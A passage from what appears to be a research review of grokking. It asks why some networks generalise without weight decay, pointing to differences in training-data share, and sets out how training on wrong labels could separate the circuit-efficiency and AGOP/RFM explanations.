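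Results without weight decay may differ partly because the experiments used different amounts of data. Kumar and colleagues' network grokked without weight decay when trained on 90% of the table, while the networks that failed to grok in Tian's experiments and in those of Mallinar and colleagues were trained on 40%. Training on more of the table may leave so few ways to fit the data without learning the general rule that a network can find the rule without weight decay. The optimisers and network widths also differed, so this explanation will remain a guess until someone varies only the share of data.

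Training on some wrong labels may be the best way to tell the explanations apart, but most of the direct evidence is about final accuracy, not the delay before generalisation. *K-Inverse-RFM* found that wrong labels reduce accuracy far more in RFMs than in networks, as expected if the matrix is computed from a predictor that fits those labels exactly. The circuit efficiency explanation predicts that, with strong enough weight decay, a network's training accuracy on the wrong labels should fall as its test accuracy rises, which researchers could check. The AGOP explanation predicts no such fall in an RFM without ridge regularisation, because the RFM fits the wrong labels exactly in every round.
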